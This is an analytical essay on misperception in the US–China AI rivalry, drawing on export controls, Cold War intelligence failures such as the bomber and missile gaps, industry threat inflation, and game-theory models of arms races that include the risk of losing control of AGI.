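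The separation broke down under Xi. Kot collected every Chinese entry on the Entity List and used a language model to sort the reasons for each listing. The list is the US Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. The number of Chinese entries listed for supporting military use in China rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. By then Washington had moved from listing individual companies to restricting advanced chips for the whole country.

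Kot concludes that the evidence supports both predictions. The timing fits them, and American officials cited military-civil fusion when they listed 175 Chinese companies. But a stated reason can be weak evidence of motive, because officials who mainly wanted to slow China's economy would also have given a military reason.

Kot acknowledges that hostility could also explain the whole pattern. A government that already fears a rival will tighten its controls and stop believing in harmless civilian uses. In 1909, for example, the major naval powers agreed to sort wartime cargoes into military, mixed and free goods, but they dropped the scheme as soon as the First World War began. The pattern also disappears when two states are on good terms. In the 1980s the United States knowingly sold China military equipment because both opposed the Soviet Union. A better test would compare two periods of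 equal hostility in which civilian and military industry were separate to different degrees, but Kot doubts that such periods exist.

A state can also misjudge how separate a rival's industries are from its military. In 2005 the American defence contractor Harris formed a joint venture with part of a Chinese military electronics group, which behaved much like an ordinary company. Kot suggests Americans were overconfident in those years because they expected trade to make China more liberal. More recently, the error may have been to treat civilian companies as military ones. The smartphone maker Xiaomi used legal pressure to get off a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, although some analysts think the Pentagon gave way only to avoid revealing secret intelligence in court.

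### Is China racing to AGI or superintelligence?

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting less safety work in order to lead, which goes further than wanting AGI. In *The most dangerous fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that China is not obviously one of them. He thinks the real race to AGI is between American companies. He also finds that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. Technology companies there have promoted them, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes.

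According to the Wire China article, in September 2025 most of the Chinese government's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and the country's leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The leaders wanted AI to help China move beyond low-cost exports, so they supplied data and computing to both large and small firms. There was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues, writing a year later, still did not find China "obviously talking or behaving" in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also saw less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. But China's public behavior might not reveal a race conducted in secret.

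Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and national ministries have backed since 2020, and to AGI programmes in Beijing, Shanghai and Anhui. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. *Wuhan’s AI Development*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise treats AGI as a shared aim of Chinese companies, institutes and the national government.

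Johnson relies heavily on official documents, and some of them cannot bear the weight he puts on them:

- In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson calls the session a tacit endorsement of AGI, but the words would suit almost any industrial policy.
- In June the industry ministry told officials to plan "general large models" alongside industry-specific ones. Johnson takes this as a sign that AGI had entered national strategy. The Chinese phrase means models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots.
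- In August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" Opinions on spreading AI through the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson quotes passages on AI agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", none of which names AGI.

The city programmes are better evidence because they name AGI. In April 2025, for example, Shanghai's government issued a notice that divided AGI into subfields such as robotics and brain-inspired systems. However, a city might use a fashionable term to attract money.

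The national wording changed in March 2026, when the government promised in its 15th Five-Year Plan to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and mentioned general-purpose large models separately. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that readers can no longer safely take the term to mean just general-purpose AI. She describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", since the government says "explore", leaves AGI out of the plan's executive summary and has many more immediate goals. The Wire China's claim about national priorities still roughly holds, but the claim that Beijing has no interest in AGI is now out of date.

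Qian also finds that many Chinese scientists mean something different by AGI. American labs mostly expect to reach it by having AI write the code for better AI. Many Chinese researchers think AI must learn by acting in the physical world, through robots, to reach human-level intelligence, which would take longer. This view suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. It also has influence, as Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds a version of it, briefed the Politburo at the session where Xi spoke about seizing the opportunity.

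The difference in vocabulary can also hide work that would worry Washington. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, announced a "self-evolving closed loop" in 2025 and reported that its system had discovered more than 100 neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither described this as recursive self-improvement, the American term for AI that builds better AI. Qian does not think they were hiding anything, since automating software work is profitable whatever one believes about AGI. She concludes that official wording is a poor guide to how hard China is pushing.

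Investment levels are evidence against a state-led race, though not conclusive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement that it would invest 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion. Even if the state-owned bank spent all of it in one year, that would be less than a quarter of what the four American companies have announced for 2026.

Military programmes are a stronger reason for concern, but they are evidence of a different aim, because an army can want them without anyone trying to build superintelligence. The Chinese government called for "leapfrog developments" in military power in its 2017 national AI plan, and the PLA contracts from 2020 included autonomous vehicles, target recognition and predictive maintenance.

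ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* imagines a debate between someone who believes China is racing to build AGI and a sceptic. They disagree about whether officials are committed to AGI, whether the top labs think it is near, and whether investors are funding it. Outsiders can only partly see the answers. The table lists some signs that are easier to observe.

| Sign | If China is racing to superintelligence | If China mainly wants to apply AI | Record so far |
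|---|---|---|---|
| Use of chips | The state gathers them for a few huge training runs | Many firms and industries share them | No known central project |
| Best models | Labs keep them secret | Labs release them for others to build on | Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly in 2026 |
| Official targets | Dates and money for AGI | Dates for adoption | Dates for AI+; a promise to "explore" AGI |
| Researchers | The state limits foreign contact | Exchange continues | Officials have advised AI leaders against travel to the US |
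| Offer of verified restraint | China refuses or cheats | China accepts if the terms are fair | Nobody has made a serious offer |

None of these signs is conclusive. A lab that is behind may release its models to win users and stop releasing them once it catches up, and travel advice may only protect trade secrets. The evidence of a race would be much stronger if several signs changed together, such as the state taking over the largest data centres just as the leading labs stopped publishing. So far, several Chinese firms and scientists want AGI and the government is increasingly interested, but there is little evidence that Beijing is racing to superintelligence.

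### How Washington looks from Beijing

An analyst in Beijing can easily find Americans who say they are racing to develop AI. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI*, the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan and wrote that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The administration has also announced that it seeks "global AI dominance". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do.

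The analyst could still misread what Washington is racing for. The Wire China article describes the Trump administration in 2025 as fairly sceptical about AGI and more concerned with keeping American chips and software in use around the world. A Chinese official who took "dominance" to mean a secret rush to build superintelligence would be right that Washington wanted to stay ahead but wrong about its goal.

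In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Scholars and state media tend to use milder language. Xiao thinks that talk of a race encourages officials on both sides to see even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive. In Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná describes a technological security dilemma in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs more restrictions. China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) describes how Kimi K3 stirred up the debate in Washington, and calls for cooperation.

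These English-language pieces are weak evidence of what officials in Beijing privately believe. Most of their readers are foreign, and the government would benefit from the pieces' portrayal of China as defensive whether or not it was accurate.

What Chinese strategists have studied and copied is better evidence. According to Kot, they have seen the American defence industry as a major technological threat since the late 1990s, and have also treated it as a model. The analyst Elsa Kania finds that military-civil fusion owes a great deal to their study of how the Pentagon works with private firms. Washington is thus alarmed by a Chinese system that partly imitates its own. Beijing has similar grounds for alarm, since American AI companies that once refused military work increasingly accept it.

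Kot suggests that ideology may affect how Beijing judges American firms, but does not test this. Marx and Engels described the modern state as a committee that manages the affairs of the capitalist class. An official trained in that tradition may doubt that an American technology executive speaks only for a company.

### Chip controls as protection or containment

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department justified the restrictions by citing the Chinese military's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and advanced missiles. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China". On this account, the controls protected the United States and its allies from a stronger Chinese military.

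Many observers thought the rules went much further and were meant to contain China. Kot quotes the analyst Gregory Allen, who wrote that the controls aimed to "choke off China's access to the future of AI", and another analyst who saw them as an open attempt to stop China from becoming an advanced economic equal. A chip industry expert told the New York Times that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war.

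Beijing could not tell Washington's aim from the breadth of the US chip export rules alone. They covered ordinary commercial chips, whoever the buyer was. A government that wanted to keep China poor would write such rules, but so would one that feared only the PLA and had given up trying to work out which Chinese companies supplied it. Earlier, Beijing could learn something about US aims from how Washington tried to separate civilian from military buyers, but a blanket ban was consistent with either aim.

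American conduct before and after 2022 offers evidence of both a protective motive and a competitive one. When the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, it officially cited violations of sanctions on Iran, but Kot reports that it also wanted leverage in trade talks. A Chinese official who remembers this has some reason to doubt later security justifications. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes a strategy in Washington of "maximum acceleration, paired with maximum denial" of technology to Beijing. A purely protective policy could include the denial, but combining it with an all-out effort to speed up at home makes it look more like an attempt to gain and keep a lead.

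In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with a rule that sorted all countries into three tiers and required those in the middle tier to stop chips from being diverted to China. The Trump administration abandoned that rule and later allowed sales of H200 chips, then tightened controls again. By 20 November 2026, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported analysts' fears that "fresh US curbs on AI chips" would strain relations. Only two months earlier, according to Beijing Review, Trump and Xi had agreed that their countries should not "guard against each other" in AI.

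Jervis described a habit of seeing other governments as more centralised than they are. An official in Beijing with this habit could read these reversals as Washington's plan to sell Chinese firms enough chips to keep them dependent but too few to let them catch up. The reversals could equally come from a divided government in which chip sellers win one month and security officials the next.

China has reacted as if the restrictions will last. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that the five-year plan China published in March 2026 was its first since the chip controls. Chinese leaders have made self-reliance in AI hardware and software a national aim. A prudent government would do this however it interpreted the controls, because a supplier that has cut off chips once can do it again. American officials who take China's chip programme as proof of hostile intentions may therefore be seeing a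 response to their own controls.

Washington could make the protective reading easier to believe by selling more chips to Chinese buyers who accept inspection. Such sales would work against the aims of a government that wanted to hold back China's economy, but one that feared only military use would give up little. There is a loose precedent in the US policy, begun in 2007, of letting approved civilian buyers in China import certain controlled goods without a licence. Inspecting an AI data centre is harder, because inspectors can confirm that the chips are where they should be without knowing how the models trained on them will be used. Beijing might also suspect that the inspectors were spies.

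## Why wrong estimates arise and last

A state may keep suspecting its rival of cheating even after the rival has sincerely given something up. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its biological weapons programme, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research, and it did. Many Soviet officials nevertheless assumed that the work had moved somewhere secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed them behind a civilian front.

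Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later said it had more than 30,000 staff. By his own account, he believed in a hidden American programme until December 1991, when he toured the American sites and found none, 22 years after the Soviet mistake began.

### Fitting new evidence to old beliefs

Jervis's account of how officials absorb evidence helps explain why the mistake lasted so long. Someone who is sure that a rival is hiding a weapon expects to see no trace of it, so finding none does not weaken the belief. In the early 1970s the US government turned part of Fort Detrick, the old centre of its biological weapons programme, over to cancer research. An official who was himself hiding weapons work behind a civilian front could easily take this for a cover story.

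Habit was probably not the only cause. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of continuing secret work. If he is right, some Soviet officials had evidence for their mistaken belief. Others may have wanted a weapons programme anyway and found the suspicion convenient.

Old beliefs can also make a rival look weaker than it is. After 1945 American analysts thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium and would need years to master the industrial processes. The CIA judged mid-1953 to be the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible date. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, after an American aircraft had collected fallout from the test, the agency issued a report that still gave the same dates. Its analysts had not allowed for how much Soviet spies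 had learned from the American project.

### Seeing a rival as more unified and more hostile

Germany seemed to have everything it needed for an atomic bomb at the start of the Second World War. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany also had some of the world's best physicists, uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia and, from 1940, control of a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Anyone who imagined a single determined government using all of this to build a bomb had reason to be afraid. In May 1942 James Conant, who helped run the American bomb programme, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

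The next month Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labour and materials. German physicists continued working in small groups that competed for uranium and heavy water. The United States spent 0.4 percent of its gross domestic product on its own bomb project in 1944.

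The Allies correctly saw that Hitler was hostile, but they wrongly inferred from this that the German state had made the bomb a priority and organised its scientists accordingly. An American official who hears that China wants to lead in AI can make the same mistake by assuming that its ministries, cities and companies are all working on a single project.

### Deception by the rival

Sometimes a rival deliberately encourages the error. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an introduction to its declassified estimates, describes a 1955 Soviet air display at which ten M-4 Bison heavy bombers, probably all that existed, apparently flew past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since an air force always has some aircraft under repair, 20 in the air implied up to 40 in service.

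The trick worked partly because American analysts already expected a large Soviet bomber force. They assumed that the Soviets, who had copied the American B-29, would follow the US Air Force in building a fleet of jets like the B-52. In 1954 they had forecast about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. After the display, their forecasts rose to about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. This supposed Soviet lead became known as the bomber gap.

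Analysts had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears, another heavy bomber, for mid-1957, but the CIA judged in *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* that Soviet units probably had only 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. John Eisenhower, the president's son, compared two successive estimates for the White House in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. In 1957 analysts had forecast 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers for 1959, and a year later they forecast 100 to 150. By August 1960 they thought the Soviets had 135. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons because its leaders didn't much like the aircraft and had decided to concentrate on missiles.

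Secrecy about the evidence prolonged the argument over Soviet Bison bombers. *Metz, France*, an account of the early flights of the U-2 spy plane, describes photographs from July 1956 that showed no Bisons at any of nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The White House turned down Air Force requests for more B-52s because of these photographs. But when the CIA gave out new Bison figures that November, it could not explain where they came from without exposing its source, so the dispute continued in Congress. A government that learned about a foreign AI model by spying on the lab would have the same trouble correcting a public scare.

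Soviet leaders later exaggerated their missile programme. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, reports that the agency's analysts accepted this as fact in papers they wrote that year. In 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the programme was practically nonexistent and that Khrushchev mainly wanted to create the impression of a large one.

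An advance in AI may be easier to fake than a fleet of bombers. Missy Cummings, an AI researcher quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country could pretend to have made an advance and lead others to spend heavily trying to copy something that may not be achievable.

### Planning for the worst case

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet soil. Weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts could track Soviet tests but had almost no evidence of how many missiles were ready to fire. In their February 1960 estimate, they based their low forecast on what one factory could produce and their high forecast on what two could produce. They expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, but later analysis showed that there were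 four.

The forecasts for mid-1963 fell as evidence arrived, but the Air Force's stayed far above everyone else's. The figures for the first three dates come from Parkinson and Potter, and those for the last come from the final estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), as published by the State Department.

| Forecast made | Main forecast of launchers in mid-1963 | Army and Navy | Air Force |
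|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | no separate figure | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 (CIA director) | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | no separate figure | about 250 |

The actual number in mid-1963 was 91.

Armed forces have good reason to lean towards high estimates of a threat, since overrating it wastes money but underrating it may mean losing bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. Errors arise when people treat a cautious assumption as an estimate of what the rival actually has. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the published text of the August 1960 estimate, contains a small example. Analysts credited the Soviets with "a few—say 10" operational ICBMs on 1 January 1960. In a footnote, the Army's intelligence chief said the Soviets could at most have fired a few in an emergency,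 probably from test facilities, but he still found it prudent to accept the date "for planning purposes". A hurried reader would have missed the footnote and remembered only the ten missiles.

The Air Force also thought worse of Soviet intentions. Its intelligence chief believed that Soviet rulers wanted enough superiority to force their will on the United States or destroy it as a world power. Most other agencies thought the Soviets wanted to deter an attack, and to be able to strike first if deterrence seemed to be failing. No agency knew how many missiles the Soviets planned to build, so each one's estimate depended partly on its view of Soviet motives.

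By April 1960 a working group had gone through about 95 suspected Soviet missile launch sites and could confirm only one, the known test range. CIA analysts reckoned that a large programme would take up to 500,000 construction workers and leave signs everywhere. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the sites, which was hard to disprove because U-2s had not yet photographed large parts of the country. The Army's intelligence chief objected that ignoring negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation". On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

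Most of the forecasts rested on the mistaken assumption that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, widely. Analysts expected this because the Soviets kept testing the missile, but Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to field only a few and wait for a better one. The SS-6 was reliable, but it needed enormous support facilities and its fuel could not stay in the rocket for long.

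Satellite photographs and Penkovskiy's reports settled the matter in the summer of 1961. In September the analysts cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented again and put the figure at about 50. The United States had about 40 ICBMs by then, according to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

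### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken decisions

These are famous failures, identified in hindsight. Accurate estimates cause no scandal, so a list of "gaps" cannot show how often governments exaggerate. The same agencies that overestimated Soviet ICBMs also underestimated Soviet plans for shorter-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe. In August 1960 they expected that force to level off at 250 launchers, and a year later they expected 350 to 450, partly because of a new missile. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American officials had repeatedly underestimated the growth of the Soviet ICBM force during the 1960s. DeepSeek's R1 also exceeded expectations. The historical record shows that large errors can occur in both directions, so it does not justify assuming that rivals are always weaker than they look.

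A government can also be right to act on a fear that turns out to be false. Suppose an unneeded bomb programme is a loss of 1 unit, and facing a nuclear-armed Germany without a bomb is a loss of 20. If building a bomb prevents the larger loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a German bomb is above 1 in 20. Few informed people in 1942 would have put the chance that low. The Bulletin article warns against imaginary races, but even it says the scientists were "surely right" to press for an American bomb in 1942.

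However, the calculation has to be redone when the evidence changes. In late 1944 Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The chance of a German bomb had dropped well below 1 in 20, so fear of one could no longer justify the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the government continued for other purposes, including the war with Japan. Whether those purposes were good or bad, continuing for them called for a new decision, and few people treated it as one.

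The CIA describes the missile estimates as "reasonable, although erroneous" in *What was the Missile Gap?*. Its officials had made a similar defence in a 1968 draft, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, writing that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The agency was defending its own reputation, but calling the estimates reasonable seems fair for 1957, when the Soviets had just beaten the Americans into space. It is less convincing for the Air Force's figures in 1961.

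Correcting a belief does not always change the decision based on it. The U-2 photographs of 1956 helped the White House refuse more bombers. After the estimate of September 1961, a Soviet lead was no longer a reason to want Minuteman ICBMs, but the United States still deployed 1,000 of them by 1967. Some officials had other reasons for wanting them.

The figure of 1 in 20 also holds only if wasted money is the only loss from a false alarm. Richard Perle counted only that loss when he argued for arming when in doubt. If the build-up frightens the rival into arming too, an unneeded programme might do 5 units of harm instead of 1, and it would be worth building only if the chance of the threat was above 1 in 4. With AI, the total should also include any safety tests skipped in the rush.

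### Those who gain from alarm

The August 1960 missile estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which according to Parkinson and Potter supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force ran the bombers and most of the long-range missiles, so a high estimate of the Soviet force helped its case for money. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget and gained from a low estimate. Senators including John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson frequently backed the Air Force's public warnings. The Army and Navy forecast came much closer to the truth even though it also suited them, so knowing what each service stood to gain would not have shown which estimate to believe.

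Rendall and colleagues liken the technology industry's lobbying on China to earlier cases of threat inflation, in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign dangers. They cite the political scientist Jack Snyder on those cases. AI companies know more about their technology than most officials do, and many would gain from government contracts and lighter regulation.

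Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied this lobbying in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). They trace how technology companies have used the story of a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and weaker regulation. The Transformer article on how Silicon Valley sold the race to Washington is largely based on their study, and one of them wrote it, so the two should count as one body of evidence. The article's examples include:

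- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. He was testifying about a scandal over his company's handling of personal data.
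- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". SB 1047 was a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them.
- In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

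Altman's is the most damaging example because he made a specific factual claim to officials while asking for money, and one of them came to dismiss it. The other three show that companies raised China when they wanted something, but not that the speakers were insincere or that their arguments changed policy. Companies also drew opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic has called for tighter chip export controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, maintains that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

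The alarm also came from outside the companies seeking profit. Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to researchers and officials who feared that whoever built AGI first would dominate permanently. Some of these people came from research centres funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The article discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder.

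*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between countries. They linked American values to lightly regulated AI, and several senators then made the same link. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes bipartisan agreement that the United States must not fall behind China, although Democrats argued that well-designed rules could help innovation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. The institute campaigns against the industry's power, so it also has an interest in this argument.

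A claim can outlast its original purpose once enough influential people repeat it. Transformer reports that many of the most powerful people in Washington now assume the race is a fact. An official who hears the claim from a company, a senator and a think tank may count three independent sources when all three got it from the same place.

A claim that serves someone's interests can still be true. Rendall and colleagues accept that some promoters of the AI race story probably believe it. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) argues that companies describe AI as a contest with China to attract government support and avoid unwanted regulation. But she also thinks the early writings of Altman and Dario Amodei show sincere conviction, and she shares their belief that AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead.

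The claim of rivalry is also partly true. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that in 2018 Xi Jinping called on China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that there are several AI races. By some measures the United States is well ahead, and by others China is close behind or leading. A company can therefore say truthfully that China is a serious competitor and still mislead people about what China is competing for.

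If such a company would warn about China whether or not China was racing, its warning is not evidence either way. An official therefore needs sources that do not depend on the company. Those sources give good support for the claim that Chinese models are within months of American ones, but much less for the claim that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence.

The story of an AI race may also become truer as people in China hear it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan's first line described a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

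## How mutual fear produces a race

The complaint from Shanghai suggests that fear of a race can help cause one. A simple game shows how this can happen even when both states would prefer restraint. Each state chooses whether to race or restrain its development without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one state's score for each outcome, and the other state's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

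| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Government races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Let *p* be the probability a government assigns to its rival holding back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* exceeds 2/3, so a government that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome will still race if it is only 60% sure that its rival will hold back.

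Suppose the rival would restrain itself with probability 0.8, but the government estimates 0.5. The government then expects a payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. Had it known the true probability, it would have expected 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, and would have held back. If the rival does restrain itself, the government's mistake leaves the rival with 0 instead of 4.

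The rival then has to work out why the government raced. Say it began 80% sure that the government was willing to show restraint. It thinks that 30% of willing governments race anyway out of fear, and that unwilling ones always race. Out of 100 governments, 24 willing ones and 20 unwilling ones would race, so the rival is now only 55% sure that it faces a willing one. That is below two-thirds, so the rival races too, and the government concludes that it was right. If the rival had the habit Jervis described of assuming that others can see its peaceful intentions, it would think that no willing government had any reason to be afraid, and its trust would drop to zero.

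Nobody in this example reasons badly after the first mistaken estimate. The political scientist Andrew Kydd found in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that a military build-up can rationally make other states more afraid, even if none of them is biased. In a 2005 book he defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. He also found that most spirals of hostility between rational states probably involve at least one side that is as dangerous as the other fears.

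Whether states recover from a misperception may depend on who knows about it. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap both sides in conflict.

### When racing pays whatever the rival does

Now suppose racing alone earns 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would gain lasting dominance. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for any probability *p*. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both restrained. With the original 3, it was an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side wants to restrain as long as the other does.

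Trust can prevent a race in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Because the payoff of 5 for racing alone is higher than the payoff for mutual restraint, a government that is certain of its rival's restraint would still race. Better intelligence and friendlier diplomacy could therefore correct every misperception without stopping the race. To stop it, the states would have to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing on penalties for racing and verifying compliance.

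If racing alone had a payoff of 3.5, the government would hold back only if it were more than 80% sure that its rival would too. This threshold approaches 100% as the payoff from racing alone approaches 4.

Governments can misperceive which game they are in. One might overrate the prize, valuing it at 5 when it is really worth 3. Another might value the prize correctly but believe that its rival values it at 5. It would then expect the rival to race whatever happened, so it would race too, even if the rival was only waiting for reassurance.

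Writers disagree about how much a state would gain by building superintelligence first. Some expect it to let its owner destroy other countries' nuclear forces or block their missiles. Fearon doubts this in an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. As Rendall and colleagues summarise his argument, the threatened states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think that spying would soon erase any advantage. If Fearon or these other writers are right, a state would gain less by getting there first than the most worried officials assume, and an assurance game is more likely.

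### Misjudging the danger of losing control

So far the game has left out the chance that racing ends in disaster for everyone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, includes it. In its model, two identical countries each choose once between a steady pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. A country that keeps to the steady pace while its rival speeds up has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either country speeds up, both lose *c* because of the added danger, which includes losing control of AGI.

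A country that speeds up while its rival holds steady gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and in an assurance game if *c* is larger. They could still race in an assurance game, because a country whose rival has already sped up loses *c* whatever it does and might as well speed up too, to improve its chance of winning.

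For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 40 and *x* be 0.3, so that speeding up gains 12. It follows from RAND's payoffs that a country should keep to the steady pace only if its trust in the rival is greater than 12/*c*:

- if it puts the danger at 24, it needs to be more than 50% sure of its rival;
- if it puts the danger at 15, it needs to be more than 80% sure;
- if it puts the danger at 10, it will speed up whatever the rival does.

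If the danger is really 24 but both countries think it is 10, they will race however much they trust each other. If they knew the truth, each would hold back as long as it thought its rival was at least slightly more likely than not to do the same. They also race if only one country underrates the danger, because that country speeds up and the other, expecting this, does too. A government that takes the risk seriously therefore has a strong interest in whether its rival does too.

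In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, earning returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose *c* is 6, so a country that speeds up alone has a net gain of 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is worthwhile when the steady pace earns only about 0.67 points more per round than speeding up. If the chance is 50%, the steady pace has to earn 6 points more per round. Expecting AGI too soon can therefore start a race that a more accurate forecast would have prevented.

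RAND's model assumes that both countries have full information and see the benefits and risks the same way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real countries may not, so their results describe what happens when there is no misperception.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, estimates how high the chance of losing control must be before racing against a rival that has paused becomes a bad bet. The threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. At the 10% threshold, a government that puts the chance at 5% when it is 15% will mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma. One reader objected that leaders might value winning far more than these ratios assume, for example if they thought superintelligence could keep them alive more or less forever.

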